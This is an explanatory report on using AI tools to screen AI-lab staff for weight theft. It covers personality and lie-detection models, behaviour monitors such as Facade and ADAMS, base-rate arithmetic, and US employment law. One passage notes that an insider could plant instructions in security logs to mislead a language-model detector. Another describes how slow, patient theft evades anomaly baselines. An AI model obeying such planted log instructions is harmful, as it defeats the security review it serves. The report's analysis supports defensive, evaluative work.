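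Combining two weak correlations can produce an even weaker one. If a model's score correlates at 0.29 with a questionnaire, the questionnaire correlates at 0.32 with misconduct, and the model's score contains no other relevant information, the score would correlate with misconduct at about 0.09. In the earlier example, the 100 people with the worst scores would include about 7 of the 50 offenders, compared with 5 by chance. A model trained directly on misconduct might do better, but there is hardly any data on theft of weights to train it on.

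Video and voice add information but also more sources of error. Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models on the words, tone of voice and facial movements of 1,073 people in mock job interviews, and tested each model on groups it had not seen. Models trained on interviewers' ratings kept some of their accuracy, while those trained on candidates' self-descriptions showed little sign of measuring anything. A model can therefore learn what impression a person makes on an interviewer, which a good manipulator controls. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found that one commercial product gave the same actress different personality scores when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and that adding a bookshelf behind a candidate also changed the result.

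### Can a language model tell when someone is lying?

People are poor at detecting lies. In a 2006 review of the research, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model could be more accurate than that and still be useless for deciding who keeps their access to model weights.

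Models detect lies well when the lies resemble the ones they trained on. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained a small model on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It classified new statements of the same kinds with about 79 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on two of the subjects and tested it on the third, accuracy fell close to chance. The model had apparently learned how people lie about particular subjects, and nobody has a collection of lies told by people who were stealing model weights to train a model on.

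General-purpose models avoid that training problem but have others. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, had AI judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth, in 12 experiments. In one set of results, the AI recognised 85.8 per cent of the lies but only 19.5 per cent of the true statements, because it called nearly everybody a liar. With equal numbers of each, that is an overall accuracy of about 53 per cent. A security team that saw only the figure for lies would greatly overestimate the tool. When the recordings were of people talking about their friends, the AI instead believed most of them. Models have improved a great deal since, and may now be better at noticing that a story contradicts itself or the records, which is a form of fact-checking and doesn't require a theory of how liars behave.

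Staff would also adapt their behavior to the assessment. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior*, ran 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants and found that people who believe an AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical and less emotional or intuitive. Participants had no inside knowledge of the system and were following a common belief about what AI assessments reward. Lab researchers would know far more about how such a model works and could practice on a similar one at home. If a lab kept the assessment secret to prevent this, it would be judging staff on private traits without giving them a chance to correct mistakes, and it would probably have to stop once the secret came out.

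## Can AI spot an insider from behaviour at work?

Behaviour monitoring tracks what people do at work, which personality tests and lie detectors don't, so it could expose an insider who has a clean record and interviews well. Most published results come from simulated companies, but Google and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have tested such systems on the records of real staff.

### How a monitoring system works

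A monitoring system starts by collecting logs. In DARPA's ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales) programme, software on the computers of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company recorded logins, emails, instant messages, file access, printing and web visits. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues put the volume at about 1,000 records per person per day. An employer can add data from badge readers and personnel files.

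The software then converts the logs into measures, such as the number of files someone copied to removable drives or their ratio of uploads to downloads. Senator and colleagues used more than 100. For each measure, the system estimates what is normal for each person and for a peer group, such as people in the same job, and scores how far each day departs from both.

Suppose an engineer opens 40 internal documents and uploads 9 files to outside websites in one day. A simple way to score each number is to subtract its usual value and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies.

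| Measure | Tuesday | Own average (standard deviation) | Score against own past | Peers' average (standard deviation) | Score against peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | 40 | 20 (5) | 4 | 30 (10) | 1 |
| Files uploaded | 9 | 1 (2) | 4 | 3 (2) | 3 |

Averaging the two scores in each row gives 2.5 for documents and 3.5 for uploads, so the day's total is 6. That total means little until it is compared with other people's. Analysts with time to examine ten people a day will look at this engineer only if fewer than ten colleagues score higher.

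Google's system, Facade, puts more weight on who is acting. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that the system represents an employee by their role and the people they work with, and a file by the people who have recently opened it. The score is high if those two groups have little to do with each other. Google has very few known thefts to train on, so the developers pair one employee's actions with another employee's role and colleagues, and teach the model to tell these false pairs from real ones.

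In theory, this teaches the model to compare how often people in a given position open a file with how often people across the company do. Suppose a certain chip design accounts for one in 10,000 document views across the company, but one in 100 among chip designers. The ratio is 100, so a designer who opens the file gets a low score. Among sales staff, the rate might be one in a million, which gives a ratio of 0.01, so the same view would look suspicious.

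### What a language model adds

The system in the first example can count the engineer's nine uploads, but it has no information about what they contained or why the engineer made them. A language model could read the files and the messages sent around the same time, and find that a manager had asked the engineer to send test results to a supplier. It might instead find that the files described an unreleased model and that the engineer was discussing a job with a rival. It could also detect that a code change described as a minor repair switches off a log.

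A language model can also combine records from different departments, such as an employee's badge scan in California and login from Beijing on the same day. It can then draft a case for the analyst, with a timeline and links to the original records. The draft saves time, but the analyst reads an accusation before the evidence. *Dangers of AI for Insider Risk Evaluation (DARE)*, guidance from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warns that analysts who work with AI tend to favour its results (Whisnant, 2024).

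The reasons that come with an alert may also be unreliable. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied explanations that point to patterns of activity inside the model. Removing those patterns made the model worse at predicting what staff did, but no more so on days of misconduct than on matched normal days. Such an explanation may describe how the model processes everyone's logs and have little to do with what the accused person did.

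The clearest published benefit so far is less work for analysts. In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu in which language models read security logs and pass the serious ones to people. From past logs, they estimate that it cuts the number of logs staff must review by about 90 per cent. They don't report how many real insiders it caught or missed at the company. An insider could also plant instructions in the logs to mislead the model, so Li and colleagues check incoming logs for these.

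### The simulated company behind most results

Few companies will give researchers their staff's emails, and fewer still have logs of a known thief's activity. Most researchers therefore use simulated data from CERT, a cybersecurity division of the same institute at Carnegie Mellon. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain how they produced such data for ADAMS. Their program generates about 500 days of computer logs for invented employees, each with a personality, interests, friends and a changing level of job satisfaction. The two wrote the insiders' stories with advice from counter-intelligence experts. In one, an employee whose team has had layoffs becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

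Release 4.2 of the synthetic CERT insider-threat dataset, one of the two most widely used releases, has 1,000 employees. Seventy are insiders, but they follow only three basic scripts. Release 6.2 has 4,000 employees and five insiders. The review *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) reports that one insider took 31,370 actions, of which 22 were malicious.

Li and colleagues' system found 98.7 per cent of the malicious records in their test on release 4.2, with a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent. Of the records it flagged, 93.3 per cent were malicious. This last figure, the positive predictive value (which computer scientists call precision), depends on how many innocent records the test includes. Following earlier studies, Li and colleagues kept fewer than 20,000 innocent records, and their results imply that nearly a quarter of the records in the test were malicious. If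 one record in 1,000 were malicious, about 4 per cent of the records the system flagged would be malicious.

They also gave several language models identical instructions. All of these models are now old, but the differences between them were large.

| Model | Malicious records found, release 4.2 | False positive rate, release 4.2 | Malicious records found, release 5.2 | False positive rate, release 5.2 |
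|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% | 2.2% | 98.5% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 16.0% | 80.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.1% | 16.3% | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.1% | 64.4% | 99.9% | 63.1% |

The full system combines the votes of several models, but on each release its published scores are identical to those of the best single model. The best model differs between the two releases, so a company would have to test which one works best on its own logs, and it has few known insiders to test with.

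The simulated staff are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that CERT's random sampling cannot reproduce the variety of behaviour in a large company, so detectors probably raise fewer false alarms in the simulation than they would in a real workplace. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a newer simulated test, notes that CERT also has no logs from the systems that verify users' identities and no examples of insiders manipulating colleagues.

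Detectors score lower on harder simulations. *Chimera* (2025) generates its logs by having language models play a company's staff. According to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors averaged 0.83 on its data and 0.99 on CERT's, on a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with a maximum of 1.

A detector can even do well on CERT partly by recognising people. Angdembay trained a language model on normal days and scored other days by how hard they were to predict. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen day of misconduct above a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.66 when the score covered everything in the record and 0.84 when it covered only behaviour. Guessing gives 0.5. But more than 99 per cent of the comparisons behind these figures were between an insider's day and somebody else's, so we learn little about whether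 the detector can pick out the day on which a particular person turned to theft. The detector also rated identical actions as more unusual when the job and personality details in a day's record were replaced with another employee's.

Glasser and Lindauer themselves warned against drawing broad conclusions from results on simulated data. Simulated data can be used to test whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, for example, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. At best, they wrote, a good result confirms that a system can detect threats that fit the data producers' assumptions.

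### Tests on real staff

ADAMS used real employees' records as its examples of normal behaviour. Each month a red team, whose job is to play the attacker, added traces of invented misconduct to some of those records. The people building the detectors learned which cases were invented only after submitting their results. Over 16 months from September 2012, the red team planted 54 cases based on 28 scenarios. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues report that their combined system had a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93.

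In October 2012, the planted insiders included two groups of three employees who were stealing files to start a rival company. Their misconduct made up about half a per cent of each person's activity that month. The best detector ranked about 150,000 days of individual activity, and an analyst working down the list would have reached one group at the 13th entry and the other at the 17th. However, the researchers only learned afterwards which detector was best, and it changed from month to month. Averaging several detectors was more dependable, and generally better than using detectors designed for a particular crime. The detector designed to catch intellectual property thieves did slightly worse than guessing on two of three cases in which the insider took data as screenshots.

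Nobody knew whether the company had real insiders besides the planted cases, so Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the system's true sensitivity or positive predictive value. They also could not test it on slow theft, because every planted case lasted a month or less.

Google's test of Facade is closer to the situation at an AI lab. Fifteen employees spent two weeks using their existing access to look for sensitive material outside their normal work. One of their four possible targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Facade monitored more than 100,000 employees and an unstated number of contractors. Analysts using it to examine ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15, assuming they recognised an attacker's activity when they saw it. Nearly everyone they examined would not have been among the 15.

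A sensitivity of 20 to 27 per cent is far below the scores on CERT's data, but it is more believable. It may be useful, because Google would otherwise have had to choose ten people from a huge workforce with much less information. Kantchelian and colleagues also say that Facade uncovered several serious, unsuspected incidents within weeks of its introduction in 2018.

However, the volunteers were told to go outside their own area, which made them easier to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade is unsuitable for catching an employee who misuses files directly related to their job, and that Google relies on other defences for that. At a lab, such an employee could be an engineer who moves weights between clusters every day. Facade was already running when Linwei Ding copied files about Google's AI infrastructure, which was close to his own work, but there is no public account of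 it flagging him.

The public evidence does not show how quickly any of these systems would catch someone. Li and colleagues do not report a time to detection, and no other language-model detector appears to have a published figure. Facade calculates its scores from seven days of activity. The ADAMS prototype processed data one month at a time, which could take about 20 days, although a later version ran weekly.

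### Tracing a leak that has already happened

OpenAI's leak-tracing version of ChatGPT has an easier task. It starts from a published article and only has to find the matching internal files or messages and the people who could open them. The Decoder described it in February 2026, citing a report in The Information that relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The tool may be based on an internal agent that lets staff analyse company data with questions in ordinary language, which OpenAI's engineers have presented publicly.

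An investigator tracing a leak knows that somebody disclosed the information. If 40 people opened the document and one of them leaked it, the base rate is 1 in 40 before anybody reads a message. A system that tries to predict leaks has to search the whole staff for something that may never happen. Even if OpenAI's tool works well, that would be little evidence that AI can identify future thieves.

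Tracing can still go wrong, because the source may have heard the information in a meeting without opening the file, or a reporter may have combined details from several people. A list of everyone with access is a reasonable place to start an inquiry but doesn't justify punishing anyone on it. The method also helps less with weights, because a foreign government that steals them has no reason to publish anything the security team could trace.

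### Where monitoring is likely to fail

Researchers at AI labs often start new projects, run experiments overnight and copy very large files, all of which would look suspicious in an accounts department. Facade is designed to allow for this by ignoring an unusual action if several people with similar colleagues did much the same. That should work for a large engineering team but less well for the only two people studying some part of a model. A lab could enter new projects into the system in advance, but this would also make an insider's activity look less suspicious if they could get a project approved.

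A patient thief can avoid looking unusual. The engineer in the earlier example could open three extra documents every day, or 750 over 250 working days, and add only 0.6 to the score that compares them with their own past behaviour. Ding took more than 1,000 files in about a year, an average of roughly four per working day. A system that keeps updating its baseline will gradually treat the extra documents as routine. Whisnant notes that slow attacks remain less likely to be detected, and that analysing longer periods makes monitoring less accurate and more intrusive. Weights are harder to take this way because the files are so large.

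A newer problem is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, can make that person's behaviour look abnormal. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the logs may show the engineer reading hundreds of files at three in the morning. The system can raise constant false alarms or learn to accept such activity, in which case it could miss a thief doing the same thing. Facade doesn't cover agents, because it uses meetings, code reviews and managers to work out what is normal for someone. Separate accounts for agents would at least show whether the engineer or the agent had acted. A lab would still need to record who gave the agent its instructions, since an insider could tell it to collect the files.

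Language models may also treat people differently because of how they write. There seems to be no direct study of whether insider-threat tools give higher scores to non-native speakers of English, and Whisnant knew of no analysis of bias in the field's data or algorithms. The evidence from related tools is worrying. Whisnant cites research in which emotion-detection software was more likely to label writing by ethnic minorities as negative. The city of Rotterdam used fluency in the local language as one of 315 factors in a welfare-fraud score, and the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. An insider-threat tool that treats hard-to-predict text as suspicious could wrongly flag unusual but innocent phrasing. Labs employ many people who write in a second language, so this is worth testing. A lab could rewrite the same harmless messages in different styles of English and compare the scores.

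### How to test a tool

Whisnant advises organisations to try prevention and simple rules first, and to use AI only for what those miss. Rules that block USB drives or require two people to approve a new account don't depend on estimating anyone's loyalty. The organisation should then run the AI on stored data, where a mistake cannot affect anyone's access. If this reveals a useful warning sign, a simple rule may be enough to detect it.

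Before buying a tool, a lab should ask for a trial on its own network that includes contractors and temporary staff, and find out which kinds of misconduct the tool misses. Whisnant warns against choosing a tool for its accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly. If 10 people in 1,000 are insiders, a tool that clears everyone is 99 per cent accurate but catches nobody. More useful measures are sensitivity, the share of insiders the tool flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are insiders. A lab should also have analysts review some cases without AI and compare their results with the tool's.

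Whisnant recommends looking for specific misconduct, such as improper use of customer records, and avoiding scores that predict who will misbehave. Employees should be able to contest a result, so the employer needs to keep the records that would support their side as well as those that triggered the alert. Whisnant also says that the tool's output should not trigger any action automatically. Li and colleagues' system at Xiaohongshu does not meet that standard, because it can cut off an employee's access to the internal network before a person reviews the case. If someone is copying weights, even an hour's delay could matter, so a lab might reasonably make an exception for a brief, reversible block on one large transfer, which would stop the files without suspending the employee.

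## How many innocent people are flagged for each thief?

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 people were insiders, and more than nine in ten of the people flagged were innocent. Weight thieves may be much rarer, and the rarer they are, the more innocent people a tool flags for each thief it catches.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, in this case a flag. Suppose a lab screens N people, and let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, each as a fraction.

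1. The lab has p·N thieves, and the tool flags p·s·N of them.
2. It has (1 − p)·N innocent people, and the tool flags (1 − p)·f·N of them.
3. The positive predictive value is the number of thieves flagged divided by the number of people flagged. N appears in every term, so it cancels out:

positive predictive value = p·s ÷ [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the National Research Council also calculated the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught, (1 − p)·f ÷ (p·s). When thieves are rare, a base rate ten times lower makes this number about ten times higher. The council found that the base rate affected this number far more than the test's accuracy or its cut-off did.

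Screening fewer people reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but it does not make a flag more trustworthy, because N cancels out. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a lab that cut access from 2,000 people to 30 would wrongly flag 0.3 people on average instead of 20.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed that a polygraph would rate a random spy as more deceptive than a random innocent person 90 per cent of the time, which is better than it expected from any real polygraph screening. It then calculated the results at two cut-offs for flagging people.

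| Cut-off | Result | Spies | Innocent employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the first cut-off, about 200 innocent people fail for each spy who fails. At the second, the ratio drops to about 20 to one, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing then means very little, because one in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. The council worried that security officials treated a pass as clearing someone of suspicion. It also pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, which would include an AI tool.

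A failed test is much stronger evidence of guilt when investigators already have suspects. The council considered a less accurate polygraph that catches half of the guilty. If half of the people tested are guilty, 81 per cent of those who fail are guilty, but if one in 1,000 is, the figure falls to 0.4 per cent. When OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it had a known event to explain, as in tracing a leak. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and its origin, and had identified an employee. If 50 people could have entered such a room and one was responsible, a tool with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag 0.8 culprits and 0.5 innocent people on average.

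### Two thieves among 2,000 people

Suppose 2,000 people at a lab have access to the weights and two of them are thieves. The fractions in the table are averages over many such labs.

| Screen | Innocent people flagged | Thieves flagged | Thieves as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test: 80% sensitivity, 16% false positives | 320 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| One test: 80% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 20 | 1.6 | 7.4% |
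| Two independent tests, each with 80% and 1% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 86% |

Real tools can do worse than the first row. In *OrgForge-IT*, two older language models had the same overall score, but one wrongly escalated 2.1 per cent of innocent staff and the other 81.3 per cent. At those rates, this lab would wrongly escalate 42 people with the first model and 1,624 with the second.

In the last row, the second test removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and only a fifth of the thieves whom the first test caught. This assumes that failing the first test makes an innocent person no more likely to fail the second, which is rarely true. A behaviour monitor may flag an engineer who works at night, moves large files and has relatives abroad, and a language model reading the same records will probably flag the engineer for the same reasons. Suppose the second test wrongly flags a quarter of the 20 innocent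 people who failed the first, instead of 1 per cent. Five then remain, and only about one in five of the people flagged twice is a thief. Both tests can also miss the same thieves, since someone who knows how to fool one tool may well fool a similar one.

Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council explained that this reduces false alarms, but that the gain shrinks as the tests become less independent. The council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could be used after it. A lab has an advantage if the flag concerns a particular file transfer, because an investigator can look up what the person copied and ask the project's manager whether there was a reason for it. The investigator can't do this if the flag is only a prediction that someone will steal next year.

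Gathering more evidence also takes time. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) simulated insiders and the software that monitors them. Its basic detector confirmed an average of 33.7 false alarms per run. Requiring stronger evidence cut that to 0.2, but the system then took an average of 53 simulation steps to confirm a case. Adding an analysis of emails removed the remaining false alarms but increased the average to 83 steps. Such a delay may be acceptable for catching someone who takes documents over a year, but not for catching someone who can copy the weights in an afternoon.

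Decoys, such as the fake weights in Anthropic's 2024 plans, involve a similar choice. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how much evidence from decoys a company should require before accusing someone. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations if nothing else changes. But to catch the same share of malicious insiders, the company may need more decoys or longer monitoring, which can cancel out the reduction in false accusations.

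### Alerts every day

Unlike a one-time background check, monitoring software screens everyone every day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 2,000 innocent staff each day, it would produce about two false alerts a day, or 500 over 250 working days. If those alerts fell at random, about 22 per cent of innocent staff would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the software would probably flag a smaller group with unusual jobs repeatedly.

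*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that looks for hackers. Axelsson argued that such software is limited more by its false alarm rate than by the share of attacks it detects.

A lab could afford to check two alerts a day. If each took half a day, one analyst could handle them all, at $400 to $1,000 per alert based on the counterintelligence salaries Ma reports. Keeping the analyst attentive would be harder. The analyst would see 500 false alarms and at most two thieves, and after closing 250 false alarms in a row might not look closely at the next alert.

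### When does screening pay?

Supporters of screening can accept all these figures and still argue that it is worthwhile. A lab can afford many false alarms if each theft it prevents would have been disastrous. On this view, screening pays if

p·s·r·L > (1 − p)·f·c + K

where r is the chance that flagging a thief prevents the theft, L is the loss from a theft, c is the cost of wrongly flagging someone and K is the cost of screening one person. The left side is the average loss avoided per person screened. The right side is the average cost of false flags per person, plus the cost of the screening itself.

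Every input in this example is an assumption. Let p be 0.001, s and r both 0.5, f 0.05, c $50,000 and K $2,000. In the lab with 2,000 people, the tool flags one of the two thieves, and that flag has a 50% chance of preventing the theft, so screening prevents half a theft on average. The tool also flags about 100 innocent people, which costs $5 million, and screening everyone costs another $4 million. Spending $9 million to prevent half a theft breaks even if a theft would cost about $18 million.

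That $18 million is less than a quarter of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Training cost is a poor measure of the loss, because the developer still has its own copy after a theft. But a hostile state could do far more than $18 million of damage with a stolen frontier model, so on these assumptions screening is easily worth its cost.

However, the formula treats every prevented theft as a separate saving, but a state that wants the weights needs only one copy. If both thieves work for the same state, screening helps only if it stops both. The chance of that is one in 16, which raises the break-even loss to about $144 million. L should also exclude thefts that other defences would stop. If limits on copying would defeat nine attempts in ten, the break-even loss rises from the original $18 million to $180 million.

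However, the formula leaves out the benefit of deterrence. A visible screen may discourage some people from stealing or from applying for the job, even if it would never have caught them. The National Research Council suggested that a full analysis should let the number of spies depend on the screening policy and include the effect of false alarms on morale and recruitment.

The council sketched how to do this calculation but advised against basing polygraph policy on it. It thought the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak, and saw no scientific way to compare staff morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. A very large L can also justify almost anything. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the formula justifies dismissing 100 innocent people along with one thief.

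### What happens after a flag

A lab could lose an hour of someone's time or one of its best researchers because of a false flag. The table shows the break-even loss for three possible responses to a flag and three base rates. The costs are again assumptions, and the other inputs are the same as before.

| Response to a flag | Assumed cost of a false flag | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
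|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $1,000 | $0.8 million | $8 million | $82 million |
| Reduced access | $50,000 | $1.8 million | $18 million | $180 million |
| Dismissal | $1 million | $21 million | $208 million | $2.1 billion |

The table makes the conversation look better than it should, because it uses the same prevention rate for all three responses. A spy who hears from the security team may become more careful. If a conversation prevented one theft in ten instead of one in two, its break-even loss at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be $41 million, more than for reduced access. Dismissal costs much more than reduced access and probably prevents few additional thefts, since an engineer who can no longer reach the weights cannot copy them, even if still employed.

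If a quick check cannot explain a flag, temporarily reducing the person's access therefore seems the best response, as long as investigators settle the case soon. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. The National Research Council advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

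A lab can also screen applicants more strictly than staff, because it has not yet trained applicants or come to depend on their work. The council made this point about government laboratories, but added that wrongly rejecting someone does more harm when the job needs scarce skills. Many jobs that involve frontier weights need such skills.

### How many thieves are there?

We chose one thief in 1,000 for convenience, and nobody knows the true rate at AI labs. Government records suggest a much lower rate. Herbig's 2017 report identified 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. About 4.25 million people held US security clearances in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Together, these figures give roughly one known offender for every 63,000 people with clearance.

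This is a crude estimate. It is too low because it leaves out spies who were never caught. But it is also inflated, since some of the 67 had no clearance and many more than 4.25 million people must have held one at some point over those 25 years. If the real number of offenders were ten times the known number, the rate would be about 1 in 6,300, and a lab with 2,000 people would have 0.3 thieves on average. The break-even loss in the original example would then be $114 million.

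The count also depends heavily on whom researchers include. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute (2021) counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, about 22 times Herbig's figure for a similar period. It covered foreigners as well as Americans, and spying on private organisations as well as on the government.

Frontier labs may well have a higher base rate than the government, because a few thousand people there control something that several states want badly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 per cent sure that there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Malayalam-language Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). If a lab has 2,000 people who are all equally likely to be spies, a 90 per cent chance of at least one implies a base rate of about 1 in 870. But Coxon was giving an opinion about whole companies, and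 a spy might not have access to the weights. The public cases are also of little help in estimating the rate, because neither Ding nor Alfozan is known to have taken weights.

The break-even loss is about $16 million at a base rate of 1 in 870 and $1.1 billion at 1 in 63,000. A lab can try the tool on its own staff, estimating the false positive rate by following up the flags and the sensitivity by planting test cases. It has no comparable way to measure the base rate, because it can only count the thieves it discovers.

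## What does United States law allow?

A lab in the United States can usually try one of these tools on its own staff. The *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024) from SIFMA, a trade association of banks and securities firms, describes American privacy and employment law as "generally permissive" of employers' efforts to protect their assets. Lie detectors are the main exception. Most of the other rules require an employer to warn people, get their consent or let them see and challenge the result, which can make it harder to catch a spy.

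### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. An employer may not require, request or suggest a test, ask about the results of an earlier one, or punish anyone for refusing. The act's regulations also prohibit bluffing, such as leaving an unconnected polygraph in an interview room to encourage a confession. A private lab therefore can't use the polygraph to draw out confessions, a benefit that officials often cite in its defence.

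The Employee Polygraph Protection Act covers polygraphs, voice-stress analysers and any "similar device" whose results are used to judge a person's honesty. It covers voice-stress analysers even if they give no verdict on honesty. It excludes written and oral honesty tests, even if a machine scores them, so it does not stop employers from using integrity tests.

The ban clearly covers an AI tool that listens for stress in an engineer's voice, and it probably covers one that tracks pupils to detect lies. Hinkle (2021), in *The Modern Lie Detector*, argued for applying the act to video-interview software that analyses tone, word choice and facial movements. It is less clear whether the ban covers a language model that judges whether a written answer is truthful, because the model resembles a machine-scored test as much as a lie-detecting device. Comparing the answer with court records or travel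 dates is ordinary fact-checking, so the ban should not apply.

Some states go further. Massachusetts also bans written examinations that employers use to detect deception. One applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS over an AI video-interview platform that scored "reliability, honesty, and integrity". According to the law firm Proskauer, the case survived a motion to dismiss and then settled. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* explains that a federal judge dismissed the lie-detector claim in a later case against JPMorgan because the applicant had shown only that the software could detect deception, not that the bank used it for that purpose. A lab's security team would find that defence hard to use, since it would want the tool in order to learn whether someone was lying.

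The federal act has two exemptions that matter to labs. The first lets the federal government test some contractors' staff, including those of Defense Department contractors, for counterintelligence purposes. It does not let the contractors run the tests themselves, so a lab with a Pentagon contract would still have to leave testing to the government.

The second lets any private employer request a polygraph, but no other kind of lie detector, while investigating a specific loss, such as the theft of trade secrets. The employee must have had access to the stolen property, and the employer needs a reasonable suspicion based on more than that access. The employer must also explain the incident and its suspicion in a signed statement at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. If someone had copied weights from a server, the lab could ask the engineer whose account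 made the copy to take a polygraph, but it couldn't test everyone who could log in. An alert that identifies a particular file transfer might help justify the suspicion, but a risk score alone probably wouldn't, because the regulations require an "observable, articulable basis in fact".

Even then, the employer can't dismiss someone solely for failing or refusing the test, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The employer also needs other evidence, such as the facts behind its suspicion.

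From January 2027, a new California law will also bar employers in the state from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. The law exempts some work under federal defence contracts, according to the text on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site (*AB 1883*, 2026). At Californian labs, it would rule out most uses of the brain measures that Althaus and Baumann want scientists to develop, at least on current employees.

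### Medical and psychological tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations according to when they take place. An employer may not require one before making a job offer. After an offer, the employer may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. Once someone has started work, a required examination must be job-related and necessary for the business.

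The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, treats personality tests as medical if they are designed to identify mental disorders, but not if they measure honesty, preferences or habits, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR.

The leading case is the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) recounts that Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted promotion to take nine tests. These included questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it was only measuring personality, but the appeals court held that the MMPI was a medical examination because it rates people for traits such as depression, paranoia and mania, and high scores can contribute to a diagnosis.

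Other judges may disagree. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a blog post from the law journal MTTLR, describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over personality tests given before a job offer. Neither court's decisions bind federal judges in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters.

An ordinary integrity test is therefore fairly safe legally at any stage. A test for psychopathy or extreme narcissism is riskier, because those traits overlap with recognised personality disorders. An AI tool that rates emotional stability from staff messages could pose the same risk, even though no one takes a test. If its scores closely tracked depression, an employee could argue that the lab had secretly given them a medical examination. In 2025 the Seventh Circuit ruled that an employee who had to take an improper fitness examination could recover lost pay, according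 to Barnes & Thornburg's *Misapplied Employee Fitness Exam Leads to Back Pay Under ADA*.

Nuclear operators can point to federal rules that require them to test workers psychologically. A lab has no such rule, so it would have to prove for itself that the tests meet a business need. That would be difficult because these tests only weakly predict recorded misconduct.

### Background reports and AI profiles

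The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies when an employer buys a report about someone, even one unrelated to credit, from an outside company that compiles information on people. The employer must tell the person in a separate document and get their written permission. Before acting against the person because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can dispute mistakes, and the company that compiled the report must investigate.

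Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes that the act covers reports used for decisions about promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. A lab that buys continuous vetting from a data company would probably have to follow these steps if it moved an engineer off work with weights because of an alert.

Searches that a lab carries out itself generally fall outside the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. AI labs can do such searches more easily than most employers because they can use their own models, rather than a vendor, to read company registers and court files. The act also imposes fewer duties when an employer hires outside investigators to look into suspected misconduct. The employer doesn't need the person's permission first, but must give them a summary of the investigators' report if it acts against them because of it.

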